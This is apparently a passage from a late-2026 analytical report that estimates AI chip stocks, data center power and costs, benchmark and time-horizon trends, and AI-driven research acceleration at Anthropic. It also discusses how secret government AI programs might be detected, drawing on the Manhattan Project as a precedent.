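The main uncertainty in this step is that the maximum speeds come from data sheets, while real performance also depends on the task. For example, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year by the 8-bit measure, while capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

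Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 the rate was roughly sixfold a year. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and any slowdown may have occurred because buyers were between generations of chips. An older Epoch AI figure of 3.3-fold a year is consistent with this estimate because it covers the total stock of computing capacity since 2022, including the surge of 2023.

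The world's total stock of AI chips was equivalent to around 20 million H100s at about the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. It must be much larger now. Broadcom alone shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026.

### From chips to electricity

To estimate electricity demand, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's rated power by 2.5, which allows for the rest of the server, networking, cooling and other equipment. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so the data center needs about 1,750 watts for each one.

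Figures published by CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, suggest that the multiplier of 2.5 is about right, or slightly low, for the chips it added in 2024. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership calculates that CoreWeave added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of capacity that year, or 1,472 watts per chip. That probably excludes cooling and other building needs, which typically add 20 to 40 percent at full load. Including them would bring the total to between 1,770 and 2,060 watts per chip.

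CoreWeave's records are also reasonably consistent. Epoch AI estimates from the company's chips that it had 781,000 H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, while an estimate from its power capacity gives 734,000. Renting out the estimated chips at typical prices would have earned CoreWeave about $4.9 billion that year, compared with its actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

The overhead for cooling and other equipment is the largest uncertainty in estimating power capacity from chip counts. Data centers typically use an average of 60 to 80 percent of their capacity. As of mid-2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI used tens of gigawatts worldwide (a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts), comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

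### Reading a site from permits and satellite images

Researchers can also start with a building and work back to the chips inside it. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database, rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Free, low-resolution satellite images show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. Sharper images, which Epoch AI often has to buy, let its researchers count the fans on each cooling unit.

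The cooling equipment gives an estimate of the power that the computers can use, called IT power:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide, and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit gave the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 megawatts of cooling by industry conversions.

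Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a data center's true cooling capacity could be between half and twice Epoch AI's estimate. When Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. But the researchers had adjusted the model using the same data, so errors at new sites may be larger. They expect an IT power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

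Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The model also doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, because their cooling equipment is hard to see from above.

Permits help with these problems. US data centers normally need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications list how many generators there are and the power of each. Utility records can also show planned sites. MISO, a US grid operator, reported announcements of new electricity demand in 2024, many of them for large data centers. Both kinds of record describe plans, which is their main weakness. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025, and a permit filed before then would not have shown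 the delay. Generators can also supply much less power than the data center uses, especially at the largest sites.

Combining several sources gives a better estimate than using any one of them alone. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, Epoch AI had six estimates ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and it settled on 147.

Converting power to computing capacity adds another uncertainty, because satellite images can't show which chips are inside. A building with 100 megawatts of IT power could run about 68,000 H100s at 1,472 watts each, or about 48,000 of Nvidia's B200s, Blackwell chips that need about 2,080 watts each. Those B200s would have the computing capacity of about 120,000 H100s. Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time.

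### The largest American and Chinese sites

In September 2026 the largest AI data center by power was Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts. By November an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had overtaken it at about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 still has the most computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's overview of its database. The figures below for Chinese data centers come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026).

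| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 789 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, China | 221 MW | 123,000 | 557 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 |

Huawei's Horinger site, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 but 18 percent of its power, because Huawei's chips are less efficient. Comparing the two countries only by electricity would make China's position look more than twice as strong as comparing them by computing capacity would. The Bayin Ulanqab site, which ByteDance may use, is larger, with about 11 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

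According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Computing capacity has grown faster because newer chips do more computation per watt.

Official Chinese figures provide a rough check on the satellite estimates. China Daily reports that Inner Mongolia, where both Chinese sites are located, had 297,000 petaflops of AI computing in May 2026, about a seventh of the national total. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. An H100 can perform about two petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic and half that in 16-bit, and the newspaper doesn't specify which the officials used. The region's capacity would therefore be between 150,000 and 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimates for the two sites total 204,000, which is within that range.

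Multiplying by seven gives 1.1 million to 2.1 million H100-equivalents for all of China. That is 5 to 10 percent of the world stock at the end of 2025, although the regional share is approximate and Chinese companies can also rent computing abroad.

China will probably find it easier to add buildings and power than chips. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports plans for a site of roughly one gigawatt, about the size of New Carlisle. The site could begin operating in late 2027 or early 2028. But advanced memory is scarce in China. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China's own usable supply in 2028, its chip output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

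### How much of the world's capacity the databases cover

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues compiled public records of more than 500 AI supercomputers and estimated that these held 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Epoch AI's newer data center database covers an estimated 46 percent of all AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence range of 30 to 79 percent.

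Public knowledge has clearly improved, but the two percentages come from databases with different rules. The newer one mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and those that will need less than about 100 megawatts when complete. It also covers the United States better than other countries. Most of the missing 54 percent is therefore probably in ordinary small, old or foreign data centers, and its size can't be used to estimate how much is secret.

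The 96 sites in the database have 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. If they made up the same share of the world's AI power as of its computing capacity, the total would be

15.1 gigawatts ÷ 0.46 = about 33 gigawatts.

The confidence range for the database's coverage would put the total between 19 and 50 gigawatts. The middle figure may be too low, because the older sites the database leaves out probably use more power for the same amount of computing.

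### What $46.0 billion could buy

The Pentagon has requested $46.0 billion for AI computing. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utilities.

$46.0 billion ÷ $38 billion per gigawatt = 1.21 gigawatts

If that much capacity were on one site, it would be the largest AI data center operating today, 17 percent larger than New Carlisle and 28 percent larger than Colossus 2. But it would be only about half the 2.26 gigawatts that Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Wisconsin site to reach in 2028.

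The Pentagon might well get less. If secure buildings for classified work cost twice as much as commercial ones, the total price would be $50 billion per gigawatt and the money would buy 0.92 gigawatts. The request includes $12.3 billion from an account that normally pays for operations. If none of that went to new equipment or buildings, the remaining $33.7 billion would buy 0.89 gigawatts at the commercial price. But if the Pentagon already had suitable buildings and power, it could spend everything on servers and networking and get about 1.8 gigawatts.

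1.21 gigawatts would provide about 1.4 million H100-equivalents if the chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2. That would be a huge computer for a government, but it is less than Broadcom shipped for Google in one quarter of 2026. If Congress funds the request, the Pentagon will have computing on the scale of one leading company site, while several companies each operate many sites.

Epoch AI estimates the cost of every site by multiplying its power by the same price per gigawatt, whatever its chips or location. Its $6.4 billion figure for Horinger therefore isn't evidence of what Huawei spent.

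### The chip accounting limit

Chip estimates can also limit the size of a hidden program, which lists of public projects can't do. A program that owns its chips must have got them from the total supply, so

hidden chips ≤ chips produced − chips traced to known owners.

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. Total capacity was equivalent to 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. The other 29 percent, equivalent to 5.8 million H100s, includes capacity held by other known owners, such as CoreWeave and xAI (now part of SpaceX).

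For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI has also subtracted these smaller owners, which leaves roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing capacity without a listed owner. Nvidia supplied more than 60 percent of the world's capacity, so that quarter is at least 3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figures are not fully consistent, because it also estimates that xAI's 550,000 H100-equivalents were about 3 percent of Nvidia's sales, which would put the remainder nearer 4.6 million. Either amount would fill several sites the size of Colossus 2.

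Very little of this remainder has to be secret. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists the likely owners: dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects that foreign governments support, businesses that buy their own chips, and research organizations such as the US national laboratories. Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025. The remainder is a generous upper bound on hidden ownership of Nvidia chips, and researchers could lower it by identifying more of the smaller owners.

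The ceiling is uncertain because subtraction magnifies errors. Epoch AI calculates the big companies' holdings largely from their estimated shares of Nvidia's revenue. If the five largest owned 55 percent of Nvidia's computing capacity instead of the estimated 60, the remainder would rise from 25 to 30 percent, an increase of a fifth. A program could also use chips that Epoch AI doesn't track, although the makers it covers account for the large majority of world capacity.

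Smuggling shows how much computing can escape ordinary records. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls. The upper figure exceeds the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch's median estimate of the Nvidia computing that China has obtained legally since 2022 is only 400,000 H100-equivalents. Researchers detected the smuggling but can measure it only to within a factor of about five.

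Epoch AI also uses customs and production data to estimate where AI chips are. Comparing those estimates with known data centers could show whether a country has more chips than those data centers account for.

### Could a large site go unnoticed?

Epoch AI's data center methodology doesn't give a probability of detecting a covert site, and its 46 percent coverage can't be used as that probability. The percentage depends partly on which data centers the researchers chose to study. It is also based on capacity, so one very large site can affect it more than dozens of small ones.

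Size has the most effect on whether outsiders notice a data center. Epoch AI's researchers say that large data centers are more likely to attract reports, and that they miss many below 100 megawatts. A secret site as large as Colossus 2 would need about as much electricity as San Diego, and someone outside the program would probably notice it before long. A site a tenth of that size would be much easier to miss.

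But the researchers usually start with a company announcement, a news story or an existing database, and then use satellite images to study the site. A classified program would produce fewer of these leads, so the researchers' success at finding commercial data centers probably overstates the chance of finding a secret one.

Finding a program's data center may not reveal the program either. Epoch AI sometimes can't tell who uses a data center, even one it has measured well.

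### Government work on company computers

The chip accounting limit has a serious weakness, which is that it applies only to chips a government owns, and a government can also rent them. Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. If an intelligence agency ran a secret AI program on Amazon's or Microsoft's machines, those chips would already be traced to known owners, and the unexplained remainder wouldn't change.

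The five biggest owners of AI chips had about 14.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If they rented 5 percent of that to secret government programs, those programs would have 710,000 H100-equivalents, nearly two thirds of the capacity of Colossus 2. There is no evidence for the 5 percent figure, but the chip count couldn't rule it out. The US military already buys cloud computing from four of the five companies, so the government certainly uses their machines, though we don't know how much.

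Estimates of who uses the chips would help more than further counts of who owns them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents the group's first database of chip users, which covers five leading AI developers. OpenAI, for example, used an estimated 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025, nearly all of it on machines owned by other companies. The largest uses of company computing are slowly becoming public, but the database doesn't track government customers.

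## Measures of AI capability and the models kept inside companies

Chip counts show how much computing power AI developers have, but researchers have to test the developers' models to find out what they can do. The two best-known measures are an index that combines the results of many tests, and the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. Both mostly cover models that companies have released, so they can miss recent progress inside the companies.

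### Combining many tests into one score

AI models eventually get nearly full marks on any benchmark, or standard test, and the benchmark then stops distinguishing good models from better ones. Epoch AI introduced its Capabilities Index in October 2025 to address this problem. The index uses at least four scores for each model, from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks.

For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that gives a model's expected score at each index value. Suppose models at 120 usually score 50 percent on an easy benchmark, and models at 150 usually score 50 percent on a hard one. A model that scores 95 percent on the easy benchmark and 20 percent on the hard one belongs between 120 and 150. Each model gets the index value that best fits all its scores, so researchers can compare models from different years even if those models were tested on different benchmarks.

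Each model in this table had the highest score of its kind when it came out.

| Model | Released | Index | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

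The top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, which used data from September 1, 2026. Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before answering. The best models without reasoning had improved by only 6 points a year. The ranges for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 overlap almost completely, so nobody can tell from the index which is better.

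The speed-up also appears in other data. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But several kinds of accelerating curve fit each measure well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

Index points can't be compared in percentages, as dollars or chips can. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so a model with 162 points isn't 8 percent better than GPT-5. Lewis (2026) makes a deeper objection in *General capability*, which is that no measure of AI capability is known to have equal steps, whereas one degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the thermometer. If a point near 160 is a smaller improvement than a point near 130, some of the apparent acceleration comes from the scale. The speed-up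 appears in three measures, which makes the scale less likely to be the whole explanation, but the measures have some benchmarks in common and could share some of the distortion.

A high score also does not guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly tied at the top of the index.

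### The length of task a model can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, measures capability in human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do well-specified tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each AI model six attempts at each task. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

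In simplified form, the curve that METR fits is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^k),

where a larger k means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer. For an invented model with a horizon of four hours and k = 1, the curve gives:

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94 percent |
| 1 hour | 80 percent |
| 4 hours | 50 percent |
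| 16 hours | 20 percent |

METR also reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, which is one hour for this model. The model would look four times as capable by the 50 percent figure as by the 80 percent one.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person four hours, though people often misread it as the time the model works alone. The model usually finishes several times faster. Its success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it doesn't have an even chance on every four-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of a new hire's work, not an experienced employee's.

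By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the test, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, as part of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports the main results, which are that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week and that the horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, compared with eightfold at the four-month doubling time quoted before the update.

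The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

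Equal steps on this scale aren't equally difficult either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

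Models do worse when the work requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems that a computer marks automatically, but a computer can't mark a choice of research direction that way.

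Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimated horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's models could complete in real work, and 41 times as long for Google's. The estimates are conversions from Epoch AI's index, not METR's own measurements. METR also expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work, so the gap doesn't show that its chart is wrong. Naam's comparison of growth is harder to dismiss. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Four months is short, but if the difference lasts, progress on tests will be a poor guide to progress in real work.

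### From spending to progress

Money buys computing, and better methods raise what each unit of computing achieves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, combines the two as "effective compute":

effective computing = training computing × gains from better methods

Suppose computing grows 2.5-fold in a year, and better methods let each unit do what three units did before. Then effective computing grows

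2.5 × 3 = 7.5-fold.

The 2.5-fold growth in computing matches Epoch AI's estimate for the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter. The 3-fold gain from better methods is only illustrative, but it is close to a well-known estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain a year. The uncertainty range was 5 to 14 months, or a yearly gain of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. Combined with 2.5-fold growth in computing, that range would make effective computing grow between 4.5-fold and 13-fold a year. The data ended in 2023, and methods may well be improving faster now.

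Effective computing is an input, so a 7.5-fold rise in it doesn't make a model 7.5 times as capable. Only tests can measure capability. The chip figure also includes computing used for purposes other than training. If developers cut the share they use for training from half to a third to serve more customers, a 2.5-fold rise in total computing becomes a 1.7-fold rise in training computing, and effective computing grows 5-fold instead of 7.5-fold. Gains from better methods also vary by task, so a method that greatly reduces the computing needed to train on mathematics may do little for writing.

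Progress also brings in money for more computing. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the leading developers' revenue, excluding Google's AI, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. That pace isn't guaranteed, since OpenAI's revenue was roughly flat for two months in the fall.

No study appears to have found such a connection between the number of AI programs and progress, and the available counts don't suggest one. Between 2017 and 2020, the number of known projects to build AGI rose from 70 to 72, while OpenAI went from having no GPT model to releasing GPT-3. Progress probably raises the counts in government inventories. Agencies reported many more uses of generative AI in 2024 because companies had built useful tools.

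### What unreleased models have done

Several of the most impressive AI results of 2026 came from models that the public couldn't use. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The manuscripts solved or made progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000, Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so it solved or made progress on roughly 9 percent of them.

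Anthropic's internal models produced comparable results. One disproved two standard assumptions about how hard certain computing problems are, and *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplified and strengthened the proof. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on an internal Claude model's results in lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. One describes a new attack, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

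Anyone relying on tests of public models would have learned of these abilities only when the companies chose to announce them. These announcements are a poor substitute for tests because companies have more reason to publish successes than failures.

The ability gap between internal and public models is hard to measure. In METR's chart of Anthropic's models, two unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and differ from them by 1.6 to 1.7 index points. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) calculates that this equals about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. The estimate comes from a forum comment, and the commenter had to guess which models the chart's points represent. It also measures a difference in ability, not the time between a model's first use inside the company and its release. No reliable public estimate of that time seems to exist.

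Testing adds further delay. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, often longer, and publishes its time horizons only for public models. Its May 2026 list still had no figure for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April.

If companies release their models after a constant delay, public models trail the best internal ones but improve at the same rate. At 14 points a year, a three-month delay puts them 3.5 points behind. If the delay grows from one month to four over a year, public models show only nine months of progress in that year, or 10.5 points, and an outsider could mistake the longer delay for a slowdown.

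The summer of 2026 shows how this might happen. No model in Epoch AI's data from September 1 had beaten the score that Claude Fable 5 set on June 9. The trend predicted a rise of about three points, but the shortfall was within the normal range of variation. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest one big jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that its internal models rule this out. Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who notes that companies can run their models with far more computing power than customers use. Even the same model may therefore achieve more inside the company than in a public test.

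### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside look at a company's internal progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked on it from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

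Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for its internal models, the computing power it used for each kind of training, staffing data, its analyses of how much AI was speeding up work, and forecasts for a future model. METR didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It therefore relied heavily on Anthropic's own figures.

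METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main public evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis | Pace compared with March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent range 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1–2.9 times |
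| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR suggests that the 1.4 for all developers could mean either that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Lewis's objection also applies. If an index point near the top of the scale represents two thirds as much improvement as a point lower down, the 1.9 falls to about 1.3. The public evidence makes some acceleration likely, but it doesn't establish a doubling.

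The qualifier "well-specified tasks" also matters because AI does best on such tasks, but some coverage omitted it. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Scripps News' summary of an Associated Press story, describes Anthropic as developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, without AI it would be about 1.2 times the original pace. METR calls this judgment very uncertain and thinks other factors probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

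METR credits AI with the acceleration, and its clearest public reason is that it's confident the main alternative, faster growth in training computing, isn't the explanation. Better methods must then account for much of the acceleration, but human researchers could have found those methods without much help from AI. Anthropic redacted METR's other reasons, Cotra notes, so outsiders can't judge the step from better methods to AI.

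Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, tries to work out what a doubling would require. Progress at twice the normal speed means two years of growth in one. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a 2025 pilot study, likewise defines acceleration by the pace of growth in effective computing. In the earlier example, a doubled pace would mean

7.5 × 7.5 = 56-fold growth a year,

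not 15-fold. If computing still grew 2.5-fold, better methods would have to supply the remaining 22.5-fold, which would normally take about 2.8 years. Cotra's own estimate is similar: methods would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before.

Researchers would need to speed up more than that, because they also need computing to test their ideas. If labor and computing for experiments matter equally, quadrupling the labor only doubles the rate of discovery. To allow for uncertainty in how much of the speed-up came from AI, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times faster progress in methods, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labor. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough guess is 10 times as much labor.

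Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. The agreement is weak evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) criticized the company's staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

### Anthropic's own measures

Anthropic has published a more direct estimate of how much research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

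The estimate comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models. Models can rate far more work than people have time to read, but they may rate Claude's work too highly. The result also depends on what counts as "leading" a piece of work and on how the raters weigh a routine experiment against an important one. If a newer model did the later ratings, that change could account for some of the rise.

Even if the 26 percent is accurate, it wouldn't explain a doubling by itself. If people do as much research as before and Claude's work is added, the total is 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35 times the old amount. To reach a doubling, Claude would also have to speed up the work that people lead. It probably does, but the 26 percent doesn't measure that. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude will be leading research there by mid-2027. A share that has risen so much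 in six months is a shaky basis for a forecast, particularly since the easiest work to hand over probably went first.

The amount of code written is an even worse measure of progress. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions that month, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. If models are improving about twice as fast, progress has grown far less than the amount of code. Some of the extra code may be longer than necessary, or do jobs that nobody would previously have thought worth an engineer's time.

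### Secrecy and the case for disclosure

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which of them depended on redacted evidence. Readers therefore know that information is being withheld, as they do with an acknowledged secret government program.

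The company's reason is serious because details of a better training method could save a competitor months of work, and anyone who worries that AI is advancing too fast should not want every developer to have them. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in withholding them, and an outsider can't tell which redactions protect safety and which protect its lead over competitors. METR says much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Publishing it might not have settled how fast Anthropic was progressing, but it would have let other researchers debate the interpretation.

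In the public version of an earlier report, released in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. With this much uncertainty, 1.97 is indistinguishable from 2, so the public version sounded more definite to outsiders than the evidence allowed.

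The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. The company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at that rate and AI is a plausible cause. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

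Companies could disclose more without giving away their methods, for example by regularly publishing the index scores of internal models or the dates when employees started using them. Lawmakers could also read the full evidence in private, as the intelligence committees do with classified budgets. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. Private review would keep the details from competitors, but outside researchers still could not check them.

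## How much AI work could be missing from public lists

Good evidence shows that unclassified lists omit some of a government's AI work. GAO found that the Pentagon's 2021 inventory excluded all classified activities, and Toh and Ayoub say that "only a partial picture" of military buying emerges because defense agencies may keep some of their spending secret.

Officials are supposed to classify whatever would help an enemy most, so a public list may be missing the best projects rather than a typical sample. If so, the hidden work could be well ahead of anything public, even if there isn't much of it.

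Some work is certainly missing, since the Pentagon itself asked for $2.4 billion for a secret AI program in 2027. That doesn't mean the missing work is large, or more advanced than what companies have, and neither GAO nor Toh and Ayoub claim that it is. More access to secret documents might not show how large it is either, because GAO, whose review included a secret Navy plan, found that none of nine Pentagon AI strategies and plans fully described the resources and investments involved.

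Governments have hidden important programs before, and outsiders have also imagined programs much bigger than the real ones.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best precedent for a huge secret effort. It cost $1.89 billion through 1945 and involved about 130,000 people (Wellerstein, 2013, *The price of the Manhattan Project*). That cost was about 0.7% of US spending on the war.

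The government hid the Manhattan Project's cost mainly by keeping it from Congress. At the end of 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, told President Roosevelt that the bomb would cost $400 million. He warned that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" (Wellerstein 2011, *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*). A few congressional leaders helped hide the money in appropriations bills. When Senator Harry Truman asked about the expenses, the secretary of war persuaded him to drop the matter (National Constitution Center, *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*). The final cost was almost five times Bush's estimate, so even someone with access to his secret letter would have greatly underestimated the project's size.

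The secret atomic bomb project had more than 1,500 leaks, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov inferred the project's existence after noticing that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics, and he wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942, according to a 1995 book review in The New York Review of Books. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Soviet spies had also obtained a British report saying that a bomb was feasible.

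Flerov's method could reveal that a project existed but not how big it was. In April 1942 Bush had not yet asked for the money to build the bomb, and the giant factories didn't exist. The method would also work less well for AI, because companies already withhold many of their methods for commercial reasons. An AI researcher who stops publishing may have taken a job at such a company.

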